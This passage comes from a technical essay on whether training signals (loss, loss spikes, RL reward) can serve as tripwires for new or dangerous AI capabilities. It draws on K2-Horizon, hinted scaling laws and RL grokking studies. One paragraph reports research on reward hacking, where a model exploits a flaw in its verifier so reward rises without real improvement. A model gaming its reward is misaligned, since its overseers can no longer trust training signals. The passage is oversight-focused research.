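Du and colleagues' curves suggest that models with the same loss have the same abilities. But near the smallest size that can learn a task, chance may determine whether a model learns it. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. For each model size, they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

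At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers fairly well and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. But researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they would see a sudden jump wherever their model was in the successful group and a smaller one was not. With some seeds, performance on the same task plotted against size was a smooth, almost straight line. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

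Training 80 large language models from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers imitated it by resetting the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, an open model with 0.5 billion parameters. They then trained it further on news articles mixed with exam questions, repeating the process with 80 random seeds. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, one group of models scored near zero on MMLU and the other did at least as well as guessing. A version with 1.5 billion parameters always did at least about as well as guessing. The loss on the correct answers also formed separate clusters, but the overall training loss formed a single smooth cluster.

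The MMLU split is less dramatic than it sounds because the models that scored near zero had failed to answer in the required format. Resetting two layers is also only a rough substitute for training from scratch. Even so, the result fits Baherwani and colleagues' finding that abilities appear at very different steps in otherwise identical runs.

A level of loss can therefore mark the point where an ability becomes likely, but it can't show whether a particular model has it. In the addition experiment, some models succeeded at smaller sizes than the size at which the typical model jumped. A cautious developer would have to set the pause threshold for the earliest point at which any run might gain the ability, and can't locate that point with only one run at full size. Testing a single smaller model also gives little reassurance, because it may have failed by chance where another model of the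 same size would have succeeded.

### Predicting benchmark scores from loss

Recent research suggests that loss predicts benchmark scores best when all the models are trained on the same data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to compare the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The relationship depended mainly on the training data. Model size and training settings made little or no difference, and even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, changed little. The loss on the correct answers followed a smooth curve even on a benchmark where accuracy never rose above chance.

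Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) go further in *Small-Scale Experiments*, assuming that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when those abilities are hard to predict. If that holds, a developer could test one model thoroughly at each level of loss and know roughly what the next model will be able to do at the same levels. But a frontier run is meant to reach a lower loss than any earlier run, and the developer has no earlier model to compare it with at that loss.

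Other positive results come with similar conditions. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of all sizes fell on one curve of performance against held-out loss. But the researchers measured performance by loss on the reference answer for benchmarks where small and medium-sized models score near chance, and by accuracy averaged over five tests for the rest. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports low errors when predicting accuracy on 14 popular benchmarks from several held-out losses. Averages and smoother measures make sense for choosing training data because small models' scores on individual tasks vary a lot between checkpoints, as *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes. They are less useful for an alarm, because an average over tasks can hide a jump in one of them.

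Individual tasks are much harder to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to judge, or improved suddenly. The conclusions also depended on which held-out text was used to measure loss. On a test of conversational question answering, changing that text reversed which of two training datasets looked better. A developer setting a tripwire on held-out loss would also have to choose a text, with no obvious right answer.

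The link between loss and performance can also weaken outside general language tasks. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) concludes that pre-training loss alone does not reliably predict gains on chemistry tasks. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), a study of 255 transformers, is more directly relevant to safety. It found that risks related to capability and influence increased during pre-training while adversarial risks did not, so a single level of loss can't represent all of these risks.

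Loss is an imperfect predictor of task scores partly because it is an average. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast a language model's scores on 66 tasks over the rest of its training run. The network used the scores from the first 20% of the run and the probabilities the model gave to individual tokens of held-out text. Its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve to the average loss, was off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. The usual method's errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of a familiar kind.

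Hu and colleagues also compared two versions of their network, one given only past scores and the other given past scores and the average token probability, which carries much the same information as the average loss. The version given only past scores was more accurate on eight of ten standard benchmarks. So the average loss may add little or nothing to a forecast if a developer already tests checkpoints regularly.

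Some researchers predict scores directly from training compute, without using loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) does this with a formula that has two fitted parameters. The paper reports that the formula works for models of up to 17 billion parameters, as long as the ratio of training tokens to model parameters stays fixed.

### When small models score zero

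None of this helps much if the smaller models all score near zero, because there is no trend to extend. That is also the case that matters most for dangerous abilities. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around it by giving the models help. They might show a model the first part of a worked solution, show it the solution with some words hidden, or blend its predictions with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution. With enough help, even weak models solve some problems, and their accuracy rises smoothly as the help increases. The researchers fit one formula to all the results:

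$$\text{Acc}(C,H) = \max\big(F,\; L + (A-L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big)$$

C is the logarithm of the model's training compute or size, H is the amount of help, and σ again rises smoothly from 0 to 1. F is the floor where scores stay flat, L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve, and the βs are fitted constants. Because extra help affects scores much as extra scale does, the small models' results with hints show where scores will start to rise above the floor. Setting H to zero then gives the forecast for a larger model with no help.

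Van Adrichem and colleagues' best test used Delphi, a series of open models that the Marin project trained for this kind of comparison. Marin had forecast the largest model's loss to within 0.2% before training it, but the model's score on school mathematics problems was much harder to predict. An ordinary extrapolation from the smaller models' scores was 13 percentage points below the actual score of 25.9%. With hints, the researchers got within 3 points using only models trained with at most a thousandth of the largest model's computing power. Across all the model families and benchmarks they compared, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

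Random variation between seeds affected these forecasts too. The average error of the hinted forecasts was 3.3 points with several seeds for most of the Delphi sizes, but 10.2 points with only the original seed at each size. This is expected from Zhao and colleagues' results, and it means a developer should train several small models of each size before trusting a forecast.

A hinted forecast, like Aoyama and colleagues' forecast for induction heads, can be made before the big run begins, but it requires a test for the ability and a correct worked solution to every problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try it on safety tests. They suggest that on long tasks, a hint could replay part of a successful attempt and the model could finish from there. This could also save money. They estimate that a single attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack test costs $3,000 to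 $5,000 with a frontier model.

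## Loss spikes in large training runs

Developers already stop and rewind large runs when the loss spikes, but not when it falls suddenly, as it did when models developed induction heads and learned grammar. The records of large runs mostly suggest that spikes usually happen because the optimiser, the algorithm that turns prediction errors into changes to the weights, took steps that were too big. If spikes also marked changes in ability, part of a tripwire would already exist, because developers have software that detects them.

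### How steps get too big

Suppose a model has a single weight, and x is the weight's distance from its best value. Near the bottom, the loss curve looks like a parabola, $\tfrac{1}{2}cx^2$, where c is the curvature. The slope, or gradient, is cx. Gradient descent moves the weight downhill by the gradient times a step size s:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - s\,c\,x = (1-sc)\,x$$

Each step therefore multiplies the error by (1 − sc). If sc is 0.5, the error halves. If sc is 1.5, the weight overshoots to the other side of the valley but ends up half as far from the bottom, so training still works. Once sc exceeds 2, the error grows. If sc is 2.1, it grows by 10% at every step, so after 25 steps the error is about 11 times as large and the loss about 117 times as large.

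A real model has billions of weights, and its loss surface curves more sharply in some directions than in others. The error can grow in one direction while the loss keeps falling in others, so a spike may not appear until some time after the optimiser has crossed the limit.

Developers of large language models usually use an optimiser called Adam, or a variant of it, which sets a separate step size for each weight. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient g:

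$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

The effective step size is roughly $\eta/\sqrt{v_t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $v_t$ is a running average of squared gradients, so weights with small recent gradients get larger steps. The constant $\beta_2$ controls how slowly the average changes. When $\beta_2$ is 0.999, a common default, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, and when it is 0.95, roughly the last 20.

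This can go wrong because training is going well. As the model improves, some gradients shrink, so v decays and the effective step size grows. With β₂ at 0.99 and gradients close to zero, the step size doubles about every 140 steps. Eventually it crosses the limit and the gradients start to grow again. At first they are too small to raise the average, so v keeps falling and the steps keep getting longer, even though the weight is already moving away from the bottom. v jumps only when the gradients become very large, which shortens the steps and lets the loss come back down.

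In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed this happening on a simple parabola. With β₂ at 0.99, the optimiser crossed the limit at step 782, but v did not start to rise until step 845. When they made both of Adam's running averages much more responsive, the loss wobbled but did not spike.

Adam's other running average is of the gradients themselves, known as momentum, and it raises the limit from 2 to

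$$sc = 2\,\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

where β₁ sets how slowly that average changes. At the usual β₁ of 0.9 the limit is 38. On a parabola with a curvature of 1, the effective step size did reach about 38 just before each spike, whatever the learning rate.

The explanation also held up in transformers. In a model with about 10 million parameters, Bai and colleagues measured the curvature in the direction of the gradient, and it stayed above the limit at all seven spikes and at no other time. This measure can't give much warning because, to filter out noise, it requires high curvature at the previous, current and next steps. In a model with 187 million parameters, one spike they examined in detail fitted the same explanation, and lowering β₂ made spikes less frequent. Their proof covers only the one-weight parabola, and the curvature calculations require a great deal of compute in models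 much larger than this.

Lowering β₂ does not prevent every loss spike. The K2 Team set it to 0.95 for all six of its models, and the largest still had hundreds.

### Rounding errors that build up

Low-precision arithmetic can also make the loss spike. The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. In exact arithmetic, adding 1,000 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. But developers do most of the calculations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent only every fourth whole number between 512 and 1,024. Scores of 1,000 and 1,001 both round to 1,000, so a token that should be 2.7 times as likely as another becomes equally likely.

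Adam tends to make the average score drift. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* that this drift can eventually ruin a run. They trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the compute-optimal amount for that size. Runs that kept the whole last layer in bfloat16 failed first, followed by runs that stored its weights in 32 bits but calculated in bfloat16. All five runs with the last layer entirely in 32 bits stayed stable, although their scores also grew.

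Chen and colleagues call these failures "time-bomb spikes" because a run can appear normal for most of its length before the loss rises permanently. For example, two models with 404 million parameters had nearly identical loss curves until late in training, when the loss of the model with the higher learning rate rose and never recovered.

The rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Monitoring it could give developers early warning that a run is about to fail, but not that a model is gaining a new ability. Developers can also prevent the problem by penalising large scores, re-centring them after each update or using a simpler optimiser for the last layer. Chen and colleagues used unusually high learning rates to provoke the failures, and acknowledge that their findings may not fully apply to spikes in larger models under normal settings.

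### Is bad data to blame?

Practitioners often suspect that the training text causes loss spikes. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* attributes most spikes to a "bad data pocket", meaning badly shuffled or uncleaned text. It also says that the batch just before a spike usually looks normal and that the problem often starts many steps earlier. These observations fit the optimiser explanation at least as well as the data explanation.

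It is hard to tell from the guide's own examples how much cleaner data helps. The developers of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, had a nearly perfect run with one spike, from which the loss recovered in 200 steps. Their earlier attempts at a 104-billion-parameter model had kept diverging. Between the two, they cleaned the data, but they also switched to bfloat16 from another 16-bit format and added a normalisation layer.

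The best-known test of whether particular batches of data cause loss spikes comes from Google's PaLM. Its developers reported in 2022 that the loss spiked about 20 times, and that each time they restarted training from about 100 steps earlier and skipped the batches around the spike. They also replayed those batches from different checkpoints, and Chen and colleagues recount that the spikes did not recur. The data alone therefore did not cause the spikes, although a particular batch may still have set one off when the model was already unstable.

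Chen and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion, that short loss spikes stem partly from the state of the weights or the optimiser. When they skipped the batches that triggered the spikes and restored the optimiser to its earlier state, new spikes soon followed. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss suppressed the visible spikes, but the model then learned less well. Adding adjustable scale factors to the normalisation layers, with no other change to the runs, greatly reduced the short spikes.

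### Counting spikes in K2-Horizon

*K2-Horizon* has the fullest public record of spikes in a large run. To count them on the same scale in every model, the K2 Team used a z-score, which compares the loss at each step with its recent history:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}_t}$$

$y_t$ is the loss at step t, and $m_t$ is its median over a trailing window covering 1% of the run. $\text{MAD}_t$ is the median distance of the losses in that window from the rolling median, and the factor of 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Medians are useful because a few extreme losses barely change them.

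A spike episode starts when z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row. If the noise followed a normal distribution, z would exceed 5 by chance about once in 3.5 million steps.

For example, at one step in the flagship's run the loss was 1.07 when the recent median was 0.89, which gave a z of about 15. One unit of z was therefore about 0.012 nats, which is 40 times the 0.0003-nat fall in the earlier example of a skill that matters for one token in 10,000. This detector doesn't look for falls, but even one that did could not detect such a skill if the model learned it in a single step.

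The K2 Team counted episodes both in the final run and on discarded branches, the stretches of training that it threw away when it went back to an earlier checkpoint:

| Run | Steps | Episodes in the final run | Episodes on discarded branches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
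| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

The 375-billion-parameter flagship model had 267 loss-spike episodes in phase 1 and 109 in phase 2. The total of 376 is about one for every 1,200 steps of the final run. This total overstates the number of separate problems, because a spike was counted again each time it recurred when the run replayed the same steps. Of the 40 rollbacks, 35 followed a spike.

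The smaller models also suggest that bad batches alone don't cause spikes, because models trained on the same batches had very different numbers of episodes. The 7B and 32B models saw exactly the same batches at every step, but the 7B model had 509 episodes and the 32B model had 105. The 3.7B and 36B models also shared their batches, and they had 226 and 33 episodes respectively.

Most of the flagship's spikes were short but steep. Half of the phase 1 episodes in the final run lasted four steps or fewer. The median episode peaked at a z of about 17, and the largest at about 950. A few were much worse. On one branch that the team later discarded, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still too high more than 400 steps after the spike began. When the run resumed from about 2,000 steps before the spike, it passed the same point normally.

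Spikes don't necessarily become less frequent as training goes on. In *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's report on an earlier model with 70 billion parameters, the vast majority of spikes occurred in the first 40% of training. In K2-Horizon, the share was 91% for the 0.9B model but only between 43% and 67% for the others. The learning rate fell during training for K2-V2 and the 0.9B model but stayed at its peak for the others, which the K2 Team suspects explains the difference. Ignoring alarms from the early part of a run would therefore avoid far more false alarms when the learning rate falls than when it stays at its peak.

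### Ten steps of warning at most

The K2 Team also tested whether the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient across all the weights, predicts spikes. It was clearly predictive only in the last ten steps before a spike, and had no measurable predictive value between 11 and 100 steps before. When the norm over those last ten steps was one standard deviation higher than usual (on a logarithmic scale), the odds that a spike was about to begin were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2.

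The warning is weak even in the last ten steps before a spike. Phase 1 of the final run had a spike about every 2,500 steps, so the chance that one begins at the next step is about 1 in 2,500, rising to about 1 in 1,300 when the norm is high. The K2 Team thinks the rise in the norm may just be part of the spike.

The gap is similarly short in small models. *SPAM* (2025) describes a 60-million-parameter model whose loss jumped at step 198, after unusually large gradients appeared in many of its layers at steps 196 and 197.

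### A monitor that rewinds the run

The z-score was for studying the run afterwards. During training, the K2 Team relied on a simpler monitor, which looked at the last 35 minutes of training loss every 30 minutes and applied two tests:

| Test | Steps in a row | Every loss above | Highest loss above | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 5 | 0.95 | 0.99 | Notify the engineers |
| Restart | 10 | 0.97 | 1.2 | Go back to a saved checkpoint and relaunch the run |

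Every loss in the window has to be high, so an isolated noisy step doesn't trigger either test. The peak must also be high, so a small but steady rise doesn't cause a restart. The one-step spike to 1.07 would not have triggered a restart, but the long rise to 5.4 easily would have. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and the monitor restarted training from the last one at or before the first flagged step.

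The design comes from K2-V2, whose team also tried to restart only for wide spikes, because narrow ones often subside on their own and every restart uses computing time.

Going back to the nearest checkpoint did not always work. Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 ten times. Six of those attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there or within the next four steps. The run passed these steps without a spike only after a rollback to step 196,000. If the replay used the same batches, this looks much like the PaLM result, with the problem already present in the weights or the optimiser at step 199,500.

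More spikes followed a few hundred steps later. The run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past that stretch. The K2 Team set no limit on these restarts because engineers can identify a bad checkpoint when a run keeps failing at the same step, and then choose how far to go back. The largest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens (2% of phase 1).

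This is good evidence that a developer can stop a large run automatically on a loss signal and still finish it. But the monitor responds in the wrong way for a capability tripwire, because it relaunches the run from older weights without testing the newer ones, so nobody learns whether the model's abilities changed. To find out, a developer would have to keep the checkpoints from around the spike. The developers of an earlier 65-billion-parameter model did something similar when they saved records of its two worst spikes and released them for other researchers to study (*LLM360 K2*, 2025).

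### Testing models before and after a spike

In the reports on large models, whether a spike does damage depends mostly on how long it lasts. In LLM360 K2, spikes usually came with very large gradients. The developers had capped the gradient norm at 1.0, a common precaution called clipping, so the weights changed little and most spikes had no significant effect. But some spikes lasted more than 100 steps, and some of their gradients were small. When the developers evaluated the model, they found that these long spikes had damaged it.

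*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on models with up to about 300 billion parameters, says that wide spikes can sometimes push benchmark scores close to random guessing, while narrow ones have little effect. The models' developers skip the update when they detect a spike and mix the affected data back into later batches. *K2-V2* reports more cautiously that wide spikes sometimes hurt performance on later tasks. These are brief remarks rather than controlled comparisons, but they agree.

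Bai and colleagues ran a more careful comparison on a much smaller scale. They trained a small transformer to find particular markers in a sequence, using 1,800 training examples and 200 test examples, and compared both losses before and after spikes. They found four patterns:

| Type of spike | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Both losses falling | Both resume their fall |
| Benign | Training loss very low, test loss high | Test loss falls quickly |
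| Malignant | Both losses low | Training loss recovers, test loss stops improving |
| Catastrophic | Both losses low | Neither recovers |

The benign spike is the best evidence for treating spikes as a sign of new ability. The model had already memorised its training examples, and after the spike it began to handle new ones much better, as in grokking. A developer who tested the model before and after the spike would have found this improvement.

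It probably matters less for frontier pre-training, which repeats little of its text. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers have seen a related pattern of sudden, recoverable spikes mainly in grokking experiments, and those who looked for it in GPT-style language models in one study did not find it. The curvature measure that explains spikes also can't identify the useful ones, since it crossed the limit in all four of Bai and colleagues' cases. They don't know what determines whether a spike helps or harms.

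K2-Horizon's mid-training allows a rough comparison in a much larger model. The K2 Team tested the flagship after each of the four mid-training stages, including on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions:

| Mid-training stage | Spike episodes | GPQA Diamond score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 70.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 78.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 78.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 84.9 |

The model gained nearly seven points on this test during the stage with no spikes and almost nothing during the stage with the most. A model can therefore improve a lot on a hard test without a single spike. The comparison doesn't show that spikes and abilities are unrelated, because the stages differed in length and possibly in data, and most of the spikes were barely over the threshold.

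### Benchmark scores that fell without a spike

The 3.7B model showed the clearest mismatch between loss and ability. About 20,000 steps into its first mid-training stage, its score fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. By the next checkpoint that the K2 Team tested, both scores were higher than before the fall, and the loss had not spiked during the fall or the recovery.

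The team's graph shows training loss only at the tested checkpoints, so it wouldn't show a very short spike between two of them. But the model was still performing badly at the checkpoint itself, where the loss looked normal.

The flagship model had a similar problem in its last mid-training stage, the one in which the z-score detector found no spikes. Its scores dropped sharply on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, then recovered at the next checkpoint.

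The K2 Team does not explain these falls. The model may have temporarily lost some ability, or it may only have stopped answering in the format the tests required, like the models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment that scored near zero on MMLU. Answer format affects very few training tokens, so a problem with it could easily ruin a test score while barely changing the average loss.

Either explanation is a reason not to rely on the loss, because a model's score on an important test can move by 28 points in either direction without a corresponding change in the loss. The falls are also a reason not to trust a single test. If a developer had run a dangerous-capability test at one of these checkpoints, the model might have looked much safer than it was a few thousand steps later.

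### When the training text changes

A planned change in the training text can move the loss as much as a typical spike does. At the start of phase 2, the K2 Team increased the share of web text in the flagship's data mix and replaced some of the source code with worked reasoning about code. The loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of phase 1 and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of phase 2.

The model had hardly changed, because phase 2 started from the phase 1 weights and the learning rate was at most a tenth of its peak during those 100 steps. Most of the rise probably came from text that was harder to predict, though the team also discarded the optimiser's running averages at this point, which may have contributed. If one unit of z was still about 0.012 nats, a rise of 0.22 nats would have had a z of about 18, slightly above the median for phase 1 spikes.

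The loss moved at later boundaries too, and there it mostly fell:

| Boundary | Loss just before | Loss just after |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training phase 1 to phase 2 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| Pre-training to mid-training stage 1 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Mid-training stage 1 to stage 2 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Mid-training stage 2 to stage 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Mid-training stage 3 to stage 4 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

An alarm for sudden falls in loss would probably have gone off at the start of the first two mid-training stages, when the loss dropped by 0.17 and 0.14 nats. Longer inputs probably contributed to these drops. The team also averaged the weights of several checkpoints before mid-training began, which could have lowered the loss. The drops therefore don't show that the model suddenly learned something new.

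These shifts also undermine fixed thresholds. The monitor's limits suit the end of phase 1, when the loss was around 0.88. At the start of phase 2, the alert test would have gone off continuously, and a single noisy step above 1.2 could have triggered a restart. In the last mid-training stage, by contrast, the loss could have doubled from 0.45 to 0.90 without setting off either test. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that engineers must reset the thresholds whenever the normal range of the loss changes.

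The z-score adapts to a new data mix automatically, but only after its window has filled with losses from the new text. A developer could tell whether a sudden change in loss came from the new mix or from a change in the model by measuring the loss on the same held-out text just before and after the switch. The held-out loss will stay the same if the model hasn't changed.

Separate loss curves for different kinds of text can also make a spike easier to interpret. The developers of IDEFICS-80B, an open model with 80 billion parameters, plotted the loss separately for two types of training data. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* shows that some spikes appeared in both curves and others in only one, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

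## Sudden changes during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A change in pre-training loss at least shows that the model has become better or worse at predicting text. Reinforcement learning (RL), the stage that OpenAI halted for two weeks in 2026, also has a quantity called the loss, but it doesn't measure the model's performance. Developers watch the reward instead, which can jump. Fine-tuning has an ordinary loss, but it is a poor guide to one of the most worrying changes at this stage, in which a model trained on harmful examples of one narrow kind starts to behave badly in general.

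### Why the RL loss does not measure ability

In the usual kind of RL for language models, the model attempts a problem several times, a verifier scores each attempt, and the optimiser makes the better attempts more likely. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of a beginners' course, computes the loss for this as

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_i)$ is the probability the model gives to attempt $a_i$, and $w_i$ is a weight that depends on the reward. A common choice for $w_i$ is the reward minus the average reward of the group. Many current methods also replace the logarithm with a ratio, the attempt's probability now divided by its probability when the model produced it. At the first update this gives the same gradient but a different loss.

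Suppose a model can give only two answers, a right one that earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one that earns 0. If the model picks the right answer 10% of the time, ten attempts will typically include one success with a weight of 0.9 and nine failures with a weight of −0.1. Every ratio is still 1, so the loss is −(0.9 − 0.9)/10, or zero. The gradient isn't zero, though, and the update still makes the right answer more likely. Once the model is right 90% of the time, ten attempts will typically include nine successes with a weight of 0.1 and one failure with a weight of −0.9, and the loss is zero again.

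| Chance of the right answer | Loss with ratios | Loss with logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | −0.20 |
| 99% | 0 | −0.05 |

The model goes from almost always wrong to almost always right while the ratio version of the loss stays at zero and the other version rises, falls and rises again. In a real run, the ratio version moves slightly away from zero when developers update the model several times on the same attempts.

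OpenAI's *Extra Material*, from the same course, warns people used to ordinary training that in policy gradients "The loss function means nothing". The optimiser can push the loss towards minus infinity while performance collapses. When the loss uses the logarithm of an answer's probability, this can happen as the probability of one bad answer approaches zero, because other bad answers may become more likely.

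Developers therefore watch the reward, test scores, output length and entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. Entropy can't replace the reward, because in the two-answer example it is 0.33 nats whether the probability of the rewarded answer is 10% or 90%. Output length may be more useful, although a model can write more without reasoning better. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) argues that most gains from RL come from letting models make productive use of longer chains of thought.

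A rise in reward can also mislead, because the model may have found a way to exploit a flaw in the verifier. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates the start of this "reward hacking" to the step at which the reward diverges from a cleaner score and shortcuts become common among high-scoring answers. That step varied a lot depending on the flaw the researchers had planted in the scoring. *SimHack* (2026) describes a way to forecast the start of reward hacking before a run begins. The method uses earlier RL runs to fit a simple model of how behaviour changes, then simulates the new run many times.

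### Rewards that stay near zero and then jump

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest sudden gains. The researchers based one set of tasks on Manufactoria, an old browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in it. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept any tape containing a given sequence of colours. The starting model, Qwen3-4B, solved none of the test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

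Training with a pass-or-fail reward alone made no progress. Giving credit for each test case that a program passed helped for about 100 steps, but fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. Sun and colleagues then used this partial credit only as a warm-up before switching to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

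In another experiment, the same model wrote programs to predict the path of a ball bouncing inside moving or rotating polygons. It could already solve some of these problems, but its success rate stayed low until about step 200 and then jumped to about 70%. After training, the model also solved 60–70% of problems combining features that had appeared only separately in training, such as a box that both rotates and moves, up from almost none before. A jump in reward on the training tasks can therefore accompany abilities that the training did not directly target.

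Sun and colleagues call these jumps grokking, but they are closer to abrupt learning because the reward on the training problems also jumped. The jumps also depended on the training recipe. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the warm-up failed and the success rate stayed at zero. When the researchers replaced the warm-up with easier puzzles, one intermediate family led to near-complete mastery, but another of similar difficulty did not help.

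A flat reward can also mean that the model isn't learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run whose reward was exactly zero for 156 steps. Every attempt in every group failed, so every attempt got a weight of zero and the model had nothing to learn from. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found the same problem on a graph-search task. Denser rewards and incentives for variety didn't solve it, but adding easier examples to the training set did.

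Even a tiny success rate is different from zero. If p is the chance of success in the two-answer example, plain policy-gradient training changes it at an average rate of

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Progress is very slow when p is small, because successes are rare and each update moves a small probability only slightly. Going from 0.1% to 10% takes about 38 times as many steps as going from 10% to 90%. Sun and colleagues used GRPO, a method that usually rescales the weights within each group, which would reduce the ratio to about five. A long plateau and a sudden jump can therefore come from steady training, without any sudden change in how the model learns.

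This suggests that counting successes would give a better early signal than the shape of the reward curve. Sun and colleagues generated 768 attempts per step, so a success rate of 0.5% would produce about four successes per step. A rate that low looks flat on an ordinary graph, but a developer who counted the successes could see them becoming more common. Real models learn many problems with the same weights, so the time of the jump may be much harder to forecast than this formula suggests.

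The mix of problem lengths in training also affects whether reward rises steadily or jumps. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed a simplified transformer that learns to chain operations together. If the training problems cover a range of lengths without large gaps, success on each length makes the next one learnable and the reward rises steadily, whereas large gaps lead to long plateaus and sudden jumps. Consistent with this, models in their multiplication experiments progressed steadily when trained on a full range of digit lengths. Models trained on only a few widely spaced lengths went through long periods without progress on the harder problems, and some never got past them.

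Frontier developers train on large mixtures of tasks, so the average reward can hide jumps just as the average loss does. Sun and colleagues make a similar point about test scores, where results on easier problems hide results on the few that the starting model could never solve. The problem is easier to fix in RL, because developers already know which task each reward came from and can plot each task family separately.

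### Does RL create abilities or make them reliable?

If RL mostly makes existing abilities reliable, a developer can look for dangerous abilities before RL begins by giving the model many attempts at each test. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a test has a pass@64 of 96%.

Several results support this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that a better way of choosing outputs from a base model without RL matched the results of RL on mathematics, coding and science questions. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes research in which starting a model's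 answer with a cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from RL.

Sun and colleagues' Manufactoria result is the best evidence on the other side, because the starting model failed even with 128 attempts and the trained model solved the whole family of problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that RL improves simple skills until the model can combine them into solutions it could not reach before. As with the ten-step task earlier, gains on each step multiply. Over 20 steps, increasing the success rate per step from 50% to 95% raises success on the whole task from about one in a million to 36%. RL would only have made existing skills more reliable, but in practice the model would have a new ability.

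RL seems to make existing abilities reliable more often than it creates new ones. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) estimates that about two-thirds of the mathematics and coding studies it covers mainly emphasise success on a single attempt, while about a third report that models can solve more problems even with many attempts. But sampling the starting model is least likely to reveal what RL will produce when tasks are long and have many steps. Several of Karnofsky's tripwire capabilities, such as automating AI research, are tasks of this kind, and for these a developer would do better to test the component skills as well.

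### How much of a frontier model's ability comes from RL?

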